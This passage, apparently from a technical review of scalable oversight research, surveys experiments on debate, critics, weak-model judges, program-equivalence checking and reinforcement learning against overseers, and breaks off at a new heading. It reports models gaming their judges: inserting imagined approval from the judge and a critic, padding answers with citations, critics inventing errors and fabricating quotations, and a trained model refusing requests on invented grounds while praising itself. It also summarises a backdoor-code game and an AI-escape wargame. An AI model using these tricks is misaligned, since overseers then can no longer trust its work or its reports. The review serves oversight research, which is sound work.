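The ten-point advantage for debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment depends on information being hidden from the judge. A debater could sometimes settle a disagreement by quoting the right sentence from the story, and the judge could trust the quotation. A reviewer of a translated program, by contrast, already has both programs. A debater can still point to the line that matters, but the reviewer also has to understand why it matters, and the experiment hardly tests that. The gains in Carro and colleagues' experiment are open to a similar doubt, because it is easier for a debate to give judges a fact they lack than to teach them a skill.

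The two programming studies come closer. McAleese and colleagues found that critics help people find bugs, while Wen and colleagues found that training on imitated approval makes bugs harder to find. The obvious next experiment is to give critics to people judging the trained model's programs and measure how much of the rise in false acceptance the critics reverse. Wen and colleagues call for tests of this kind, noting that Saunders and colleagues had tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors but that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on such errors.

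The small number of participants limits these findings, and asking each participant more questions would not fix this. Each of Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 100 questions with the model's help, which measures those people fairly well but gives little information about how much others would differ. The outliers they excluded suggest that people differ a lot. Wen and colleagues' comparison of individual programmers only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

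Paid non-experts suit sandwiching experiments, but their scores do not show how well specialists would do. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could beat the AI critics. They think the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter, and partly because they sometimes lacked specific knowledge, such as of a particular Python library. Specialists would probably have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but they might be just as prone to confirmation bias or to trusting a program that passes their favourite tests. None of these studies tested this by giving specialists and non-experts the same outputs to judge.

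## Experiments with weaker models as overseers

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and a participant may spend tens of minutes on a single question. If a weaker model takes the participant's place, researchers can try out a new oversight method in a few hours. They can also afford far more trials. One group paid about $58 in model fees for debates on 976 programming problems, not counting the cost of writing the programs. Researchers can also set the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees by choosing a weaker or stronger overseer.

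*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who had never programmed had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce, while models argued for the right or the wrong one. After two pilots the researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. A trial with a model as the judge would probably have exposed this problem sooner.

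Alignment researchers discussed the idea in 2022 under the name *artificial sandwiching*. The main objection is that a weak model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A model doesn't make mistakes out of boredom, but it may misread a line of code that any programmer would understand. It was also trained on much the same text as the model it oversees, so both may have learned the same falsehoods.

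Another difficulty raised in the 2022 discussion is that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by accepting everything the stronger one says, so the experiment doesn't measure oversight. This is one reason to make the stronger model argue for a wrong answer, as many consultancy experiments do. One participant added that debates over multiple-choice questions leave out much of what made sandwiching interesting, which was the problem of conveying a person's goals to a more capable model.

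*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* allows a direct comparison, because people and models judged under the same oversight methods:

| | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points for both people and models. Consultancy added 18 points for people but only 6 for models. A researcher who had tested only models would have picked the better method but greatly underestimated how much people gain from consultancy.

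### Judging equivalence without help

For *EquiBench*, each model read a definition of equivalence and two programs, and answered yes or no without running them. Half the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Programs | Main change between equivalent programs | Average of 17 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler removed code that has no effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |
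| CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler rearranged loops and memory use | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | An optimiser searched for faster instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python | A different algorithm | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Python | Renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python | A different algorithm and renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, with 78.0%. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step changed scores by less than three points for the four models tested with them. All 17 models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better. The scores can still help an experimenter choose a weak overseer, which should do better than guessing but still be wrong often.

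Models tended to judge two programs inequivalent when they looked very different. On CUDA programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, and GPT-4o recognised none of the equivalent ones. As an overseer, o3-mini would have had a false acceptance rate of 9.5% and a false rejection rate of 72.5%.

That low false acceptance rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the non-equivalent CUDA pairs came from unrelated programs, and a translation with one subtle fault is a much harder test. In a closer test, the researchers started with an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly. Parts of a CUDA program run at the same time, and certain instructions make the faster parts wait for the slower ones. The researchers made two faulty versions by deleting one such instruction from each, and o3-mini called both equivalent to the original.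 When they hinted that synchronisation code was missing, it rejected both and explained the faults correctly. The hint worked much like a good critique, but it came from people who already knew the answer, and they report only these two cases.

### Debate over programs and puzzles

Early experiments on debate mostly used reading questions in which the judge could not see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended them to mathematics, code, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to argue for.

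Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate had little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters could. They investigate when debate helps in that situation, which is also the one facing someone who reviews a translated program.

In these experiments, a strong model answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges the answer right or wrong. Consultancy uses the same setup without the critic. Many earlier comparisons put consultancy at a disadvantage by forcing the model to lie, but here neither copy has to defend a position it rejects.

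The tasks were 976 competition programming problems, scored by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate, with 95% intervals. Elasky and colleagues report wrong acceptances as a share of all answers. The last column is that share divided by the share of answers that were wrong, which approximates the false acceptance rate.

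| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | False acceptance rate, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 49% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 42% → 42% |
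| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 38% → 43% |

Debate helped in three pairs, mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong answers. It hardly changed how often these judges rejected right ones. Even with debate, Opus 4.5 accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The false acceptance rates for the puzzles are uncertain by 12 to 15 percentage points either way, because each debater got only about 45 puzzles wrong.

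Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that improved, judges who saw only that statement made the same decision as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A single critique cost about $21 for the 976 programs, compared with $58 for the full debate. The extra computation does not explain the benefit on programs, since adding a second consultant did not reliably improve the judge's decisions.

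### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that for a pair to improve, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. These conditions held in the pairs that improved and failed in the other two.

One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of linked points, whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for three points is 5, but the program under review accepted requests for 3. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and judged the program correct. When a critic pointed out the minimum, Qwen3.5-35B worked it out for itself, tried a new input and found the fault.

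The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection badly. A critic correctly noted that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This was part of a pattern. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct decisions after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. Qwen3-4B's share fell from 67% to 53%, while the judges that improved stayed at 91% or above after debate. Another model rated the judges' reasoning and no person verified its ratings, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

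Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also tend to go with general ability, so these pairs cannot show whether the results depend on the conditions or on general ability. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report that the same three pairs also improved on mathematics and describe the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

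The gain also depends on how badly the judge does without a critic. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain on the Qwen3.5-122B debates fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better with consultancy alone, at 80.5% macro-F1 instead of 69.2%, and debate was no less accurate than before. Simplifying the weaker judge's instructions had a similar effect and cut the gain to 7.3 points. A reported gain of 14 points is therefore little guide to how much a critic would help people, unless we also know how well those people would do without one.

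### A faulty answer key

Debate had looked much worse a few months earlier, in February 2026, when Elasky and Nakasako reported that it underperformed consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They found that judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, and that reading a debate made them more likely to do so.

Some of the judges' apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answers. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to vague task descriptions and faulty tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the start and the end. From 1 to 10 January there are ten dates, but the correct output according to the test was nine. When the judge accepted debaters' programs that returned ten,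 its decision was scored as wrong.

An audit done largely by AI models found problems in 646 of the tasks. Such problems especially damage debate experiments, because a critic can win by predicting what a bad test will do. Equivalence tasks avoid vague descriptions, but a critic could still exploit quirks of the checker.

### Wider gaps in ability

A small gap between overseer and model may not be much of a test, since the systems that worry oversight researchers could be far more capable than their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and give both players Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, then:

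chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

A model that is 400 points stronger in general may have a larger or smaller advantage in any particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore had models play four games and compared their ratings in each with their general ratings on Chatbot Arena. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

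| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. This can help, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

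Debate's score is no better than the 50% expected from random guessing, since its judge chooses between two sides. It ranks first because random play almost never wins the other games.

The backdoor game is the closest to reviewing a translation. A model alters a competition program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on an input of the model's choice. The overseer reads the program and decides whether it looks suspicious. Stronger models won more often only because more of their backdoors worked; their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The 10% estimate also assumes that the fitted trends continue. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The result gives good reason to expect trouble as the gap widens, but it can't reliably predict when.

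### Agreement and disagreement between models

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested having experts try to settle a disagreement themselves, since a weak judge may be unable to decide between their arguments. Two models that disagree look for the exact point where their arguments diverge, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and answers the question.

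They used 620 graduate-level and expert questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process, 57.0% after reading each model's case separately, and 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could change its answer. Choosing between the two answers at random would be right 50% of the time, so on average the debates did not help these judges.

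But the judges contributed little to the better result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better of the two models would have scored higher, at 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that the models can agree on a wrong answer. The method may therefore improve the answers of honest models, but it offers little protection against two models that both try to mislead the judge.

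Disagreement can be informative even when the models never talk to each other. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprising a second model found the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If an answer has T tokens and the second model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the measure is:

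surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

If one model's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and another model gives "1942" a low probability, the surprise is high and the answer is worth checking.

They scored the measure by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used, surprise averaged 0.73, against about 0.60 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct scored only 0.52. The advantage did not depend on the second model being much more capable, and pairs of similarly sized models from different developers worked well.

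These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and those of similar size sometimes differed in ability. In the most successful example, the checking model got 72% of the questions right and the answering model 56%. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checking model weaker than the one it checked, which is the case that matters most for oversight. The signal also disappears when both models make the same mistake. It scored 0.42, worse than chance, for one closely matched pair on trivia questions.

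### How the task affects the result

In several of these experiments, very small models gained little from debate. Qwen3-4B did not improve in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 4B averaged slightly below 50% after Jiang and colleagues' debates, and the same model became less accurate after debates in Carro and colleagues' study. Very capable judges have less to gain because they can find most mistakes alone. Debate seems most useful for overseers in between, who miss a fault by themselves but can confirm it once someone points it out.

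Where an overseer falls in that range depends on the task. A quotation could settle some of the reading debates. With programs and puzzles, the judge could often test an objection by working through one input or comparing a few squares. Many of Jiang and colleagues' questions had no such quick check, because a judge who doesn't know enough chemistry to answer a question may also be unable to check either side's chemistry. Their debaters also had to keep to fixed positions, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

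The need for a stronger checker varied in a similar way. On MMLU, a checker with different training seemed to be enough, since it only had to assign the chosen option a low probability. On trivia questions, Gorbett and Jana found that more capable checkers did better, probably because recognising a wrong name or date requires some knowledge of the subject.

Program translation should suit a critic fairly well by this standard. A critic can name an input on which the two programs differ, and the overseer can check that claim by following the input through both programs, without understanding the rest of the code. Checking this way is much easier in a short competition program than in a 10,000-line translation, where the path of a single input may be too long to follow. It also fails for faults that depend on timing, such as the missing synchronisation in *EquiBench*, because the same input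 can give the right output on one run and the wrong output on the next.

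## Training a model against an overseer while the verdict is withheld

Most of the overseers discussed so far judged outputs from models that were not learning from the overseers' decisions. When a developer uses an overseer's decisions as a reward, the model starts to produce more of what the overseer accepts, including any kind of wrong answer the overseer tends to miss. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even though the overseer has not changed.

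Suppose 99% of a model's wrong answers have a plain style and 1% have a confident one. The overseer accepts 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the confident ones. A test before training would measure a false acceptance rate of 10.8% (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90). If training then raises the share of confident wrong answers to 90%, the rate becomes 82%.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Testing the judge alone measures only what the judge rewards. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which a judge that often failed such tests was not exploited during training, but a more accurate judge built from it was.

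On a checkable task, experimenters can see a model learning to exploit its overseer by plotting the reward alongside the true accuracy. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a flawed checker supplied the reward, while an exact checker scored every output without affecting training. After 150 steps, the flawed checker's average score was 0.94, but the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its answers with citations, which the flawed checker did not penalise. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87.

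A stronger model is a poor substitute for the exact checker. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with the small judges. Two versions of one small judge agreed with the large judge almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet only the models trained against one of these versions scored highly with the large judge.

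Even the high marks were misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the successful models and found that it declined requests on invented grounds and praised itself for doing so. The large judge kept approving these refusals even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target them. A different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. An equivalence check would have failed a model that declined to translate a program, however well it defended its refusal.

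### Debate as a source of reward

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether a critic can keep a judge reliable during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The larger model started slightly worse than the judge at the task but soon overtook it. The questions came from a private collection and were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the questions for training and half for measurement.

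In the simplest version, the model acts only as a generator. It reasons in private and then writes a solution for the judge, which decides whether the final answer is right. The judge decides eight times independently, and the generator's reward is the fraction of those decisions that judge the answer right.

In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides, to make the reward more accurate. If six of the eight decisions favour the generator, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. After training, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the generator's first answer.

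A third version rewarded the generator for matching the true answer, which the researchers otherwise used only for measurement. On questions not used in training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers.

These figures come from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with the true answers, so the ceiling is the least certain figure. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak with debate is higher than the peak with the judge alone. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

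### Why holding the peak matters

With the judge alone, accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly and then levelled off. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than the two extra points at the peak.

A developer who has the true answers can stop training when accuracy peaks. The reward alone doesn't show when accuracy has started to fall, and the version of the model with the highest reward would be one that had already got worse. If a method's accuracy levels off instead, stopping late loses little accuracy.

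The 45% figure probably understates debate's practical advantage, because the researchers used the true answers to find the peak in every run, including those with the judge alone. Nobody could do that on an uncheckable task, so a developer using the judge alone would probably end up below 72.6%.

The transcripts give some idea of what went wrong with the judge alone. The generator began adding remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

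In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might remain, got 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704. The generator's solution included imagined approval from a critic and the judge. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted 128.

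With a real critic, the generator still took shortcuts but no longer used these tricks. In another late example, it gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

The ability to fool the judge also carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the questions, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new questions than when it was trained on all of them, while the model trained with the judge alone lost less of its reward. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model to fool it on all questions.

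### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so it has the same incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward for longer ones. The critic could still reason in private at any length. Even with the limits, it used capital letters and dire warnings. By late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, because the reward favored attacking correct solutions even though its instructions told it to confirm them.

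The team keeps only the generator's answer, so it doesn't require the critic to be honest. But a word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. In 150 words, a critic could easily name an input that a translated program handles wrongly, but it might not be able to explain a fault that depends on timing.

Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate again produced more accurate solutions than the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. When the critic spoke twice, however, the judge's decisions became much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree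 at first and then condemn the solution in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

Solutions improved even though the judge got worse. Training compared several solutions to the same question, so a solution could still earn a relative reward if the judge rejected it less often than the others. A critic that attacks every solution makes the judge too harsh, but the generator can still learn as long as the judge accepts right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

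Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the data. Qwen could already solve most of the MATS questions, and the judging was easy too, so the group thinks the MATS team limited the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own questions were harder and their models more capable. Easy questions could also encourage false criticism, because if most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to report and must invent some to win.

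The rules differed too. The MATS critic could write several hundred words and spoke last after a rebuttal, while Kenton and colleagues kept critiques short and let the generator speak last whenever there was a rebuttal. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and the MATS results come from a single random seed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

### Weaker judges and fixed critics

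Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of debate under the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies added almost nothing without training, but they did not test replies during training. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that replies can help during training when the judge is weak.

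With the weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations and attributed them to the solution, and the generator responded with accusations of its own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after the generator replied.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong but convincing answers. Training overcame the instruction, and under the normal judge accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, with or without a critic. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test. A model that deceives because it was instructed to may stop as soon as honest answers get more reward, but a model that learned to deceive in earlier training might not.

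A critic that never changes would take fewer resources. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without training anything. They had a model write 50 solutions to each question, then calculated the effect of repeatedly drawing a few and keeping the judge's favourite. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's ratings but made the chosen programs less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most damaging arguments made no measurable difference.

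Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The Arcadia experiment covered only 28 questions, and choosing among at most 20 solutions put much less pressure on the judge. A generator might need long training to find arguments that a fixed critic cannot answer. The disagreement matters because a fixed critic would save compute and could not learn to mislead the judge.

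### Earlier experiments that used the true answers

Earlier researchers trained models against overseers on checkable tasks, but some used the verdict in training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wanted to make a model's solutions easier to check, so they trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it most for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest deceptions, using the true answers as labels.

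The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers tested them with new provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, none of these provers could defeat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth round. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and neither that verifier nor one as large as the prover became more robust. The researchers suspect that a tiny verifier cannot verify at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

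People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only on correct answers, its solutions became more accurate but harder for people to judge, and late in training most were unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge over the rounds. This matters for oversight because what helped a small model check the work also helped people who had taken no part in the training. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

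The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but never became as accurate as the one trained only on correct answers. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for checking. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that a version of this approach avoids this loss of accuracy.

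*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instead trained debaters to win. The debaters had to defend assigned answers to reading questions, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The study therefore measured whether the judge chose better, whereas Kenton and colleagues could also measure whether the model learned to give better answers.

An earlier MATS project deliberately paid a model to fool its overseer. It used Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue and a partner guesses which words on the table it refers to, while avoiding the bad ones. The overseers were short computer programs with built-in flaws, such as ignoring some of the bad words. If O is the flawed overseer's score for a clue and T is the score from an overseer without flaws, then:

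reward = O + α(O − T)

When α is zero, the model is rewarded only for the overseer's approval. As α grows, the model is rewarded more for the overseer's mistakes. With an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 correct guesses per clue but the overseer's score by only 0.05. In a second method, the model had to list the words its clue was meant for, and the overseer only had to check the list. With this method, the true score fell by 0.3 only when the researchers made the overseer more negligent and raised α to 0.75.

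In an ordinary training run, an oversight method might look good only because the model never happened to find the overseer's weakness. If the method still works when the model gets extra reward for finding it, that is better evidence that the method is robust. However, the overseer's flaws in this experiment were simple and known in advance, and no method corrected an overseer whose final judgement was biased.

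Calculating the rewards for both the sneaky prover and the Codenames model requires the true score. Developers could therefore use these designs to test an oversight method on translated programs, where a machine can supply the verdict, but not to train a model directly on work that nobody can check.

### One subject, final answers and a model as judge

Kenton and colleagues worked only on mathematics, where the judge can often check an objection by repeating a calculation. They expect persuasion to be harder to distinguish from sound reasoning on tasks with no objective answer, and suggest measuring progress on those tasks with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models in a similar way for medical and scientific answers. The reward from a weak judge climbed sharply, while the panel's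 scores improved much less and then levelled off. Such a panel can expose hacking, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a trick learned against a weaker judge can also fool a stronger one.

Marking only the final answer creates another difficulty, because a generator can make a mistake and still reach the right number. A critic who finds a real error has therefore not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming the error. Translated programs avoid this because a single permitted input on which the two programs behave differently proves the translation wrong.

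The judge was also a frozen model from the same family as the one it judged. Developers may train future models this way, but it is less like human oversight. The same trick can fool a frozen judge thousands of times, while a person might notice it after a few. However, a person could not make eight careful decisions about every answer in a long training run.

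## Training a model on the verdict itself

Kenton and colleagues used the true answers as the reward in only one run, to see how much accuracy they lost by using their judge instead. Developers who have a mechanical check usually train on its verdicts from the start. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this a dominant way to fine-tune models for tasks that need a lot of reasoning, such as mathematics and programming.

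### One update, step by step

The aim is to raise the average reward over all the training questions and all the answers the model might give to them. A common method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
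4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose a model translates the C magnitude function into Rust eight times. Six translations use `saturating_abs`, which gives the wrong result for the minimum integer, and two convert the input to 64 bits first, which is correct. A solver passes those two. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The advantages are:

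- correct translations: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- faulty translations: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Suppose a model can only choose between these two versions and picks the correct one 25% of the time. Averaged over the eight samples, the update raises the log-odds of the correct version by the step size times (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.433. With a step size of 1, the model would then pick the correct version 34% of the time.

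Real steps are much smaller and draw on many questions at once. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each of 768 questions before every round of updates. It also limited how far one round could move the model, by ignoring any further push on a token once its probability had risen by 27% or fallen by 20%.

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Yu and colleagues note that developers typically drop such questions. If the reward for the magnitude function came from a few tests that left out the minimum integer, all eight translations would pass and the model would learn nothing from them.

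### An equivalence check as the reward

Translation suits this kind of training because each translated program can be checked against the original. So far, most systems have used tests instead of a full equivalence check. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends basing the reward mainly on running the translated code wherever that can test equivalence. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical scheme, in which a translation that passes no tests gets a reward of −1, any other gets the share of tests it passes, and a second model adds a reward for good reasoning.

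Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when none of its translations is fully right. *CodePivot* (2026) compared several partial-credit schemes for translations from Python. The most generous scheme improved the model most, by about four percentage points more than an all-or-nothing reward. But a translation that fails one test in ten, and so is not equivalent to the original, still gets a positive advantage if the rest of its group did worse.

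Some researchers have used stronger checks. CoTran, a 2023 system for translating between Java and Python, used feedback from symbolic execution, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) used equivalence checking to choose training data for a circuit-design model. Another model rewrote the designs in a collection of 87,000 examples, and the researchers kept only examples where the new design matched the old one. After further selection, 3,100 remained for reinforcement learning.

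The clearest case of a formal equivalence check as the reward comes from compiler optimisation, which rewrites a program in the same language to make it faster. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to do this, using the solver-based checker Alive2. Their basic reward was:

reward = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 confirms equivalence, and m is 1 if the answer exactly matches the code an existing compiler would produce. b runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the answer's text is to that code. A correctly formatted answer gets 1 + b if it is not equivalent, 2 + b if it is, and 4 if it is an exact match.

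Equivalence alone would be a poor reward, because a model could satisfy it by returning the original program unchanged. The similarity terms discourage that, and a later stage of training rewards speed instead of exact matches. *Re:Form* (2025) addresses a similar problem in training a model to write formal specifications. A specification that requires almost nothing is consistent with any program, so the researchers added a reward for stronger ones. A model translating C to Rust can't return its input, but it could still write Rust that keeps the style of the original C.

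Training with this reward alone often failed, because nearly all of the small model's early attempts were wrong. Fang and colleagues saved those failures and Alive2's explanations, paired them with correct code, and trained the model on them before continuing with the reward. The share of programs for which the model produced new, correct code rose from under 20% to 90%. Its code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, nearly matching the compiler's handwritten optimiser (2.39 times), and beat that optimiser in 20% of cases.

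Alive2 sometimes times out on correct code, which then earns no credit for equivalence. The model therefore learns to write code that Alive2 can verify, which excludes some correct code. This does little harm in a compiler, but in an oversight experiment the model would avoid the kinds of code that are hardest to check.

### Training a critic on verdicts

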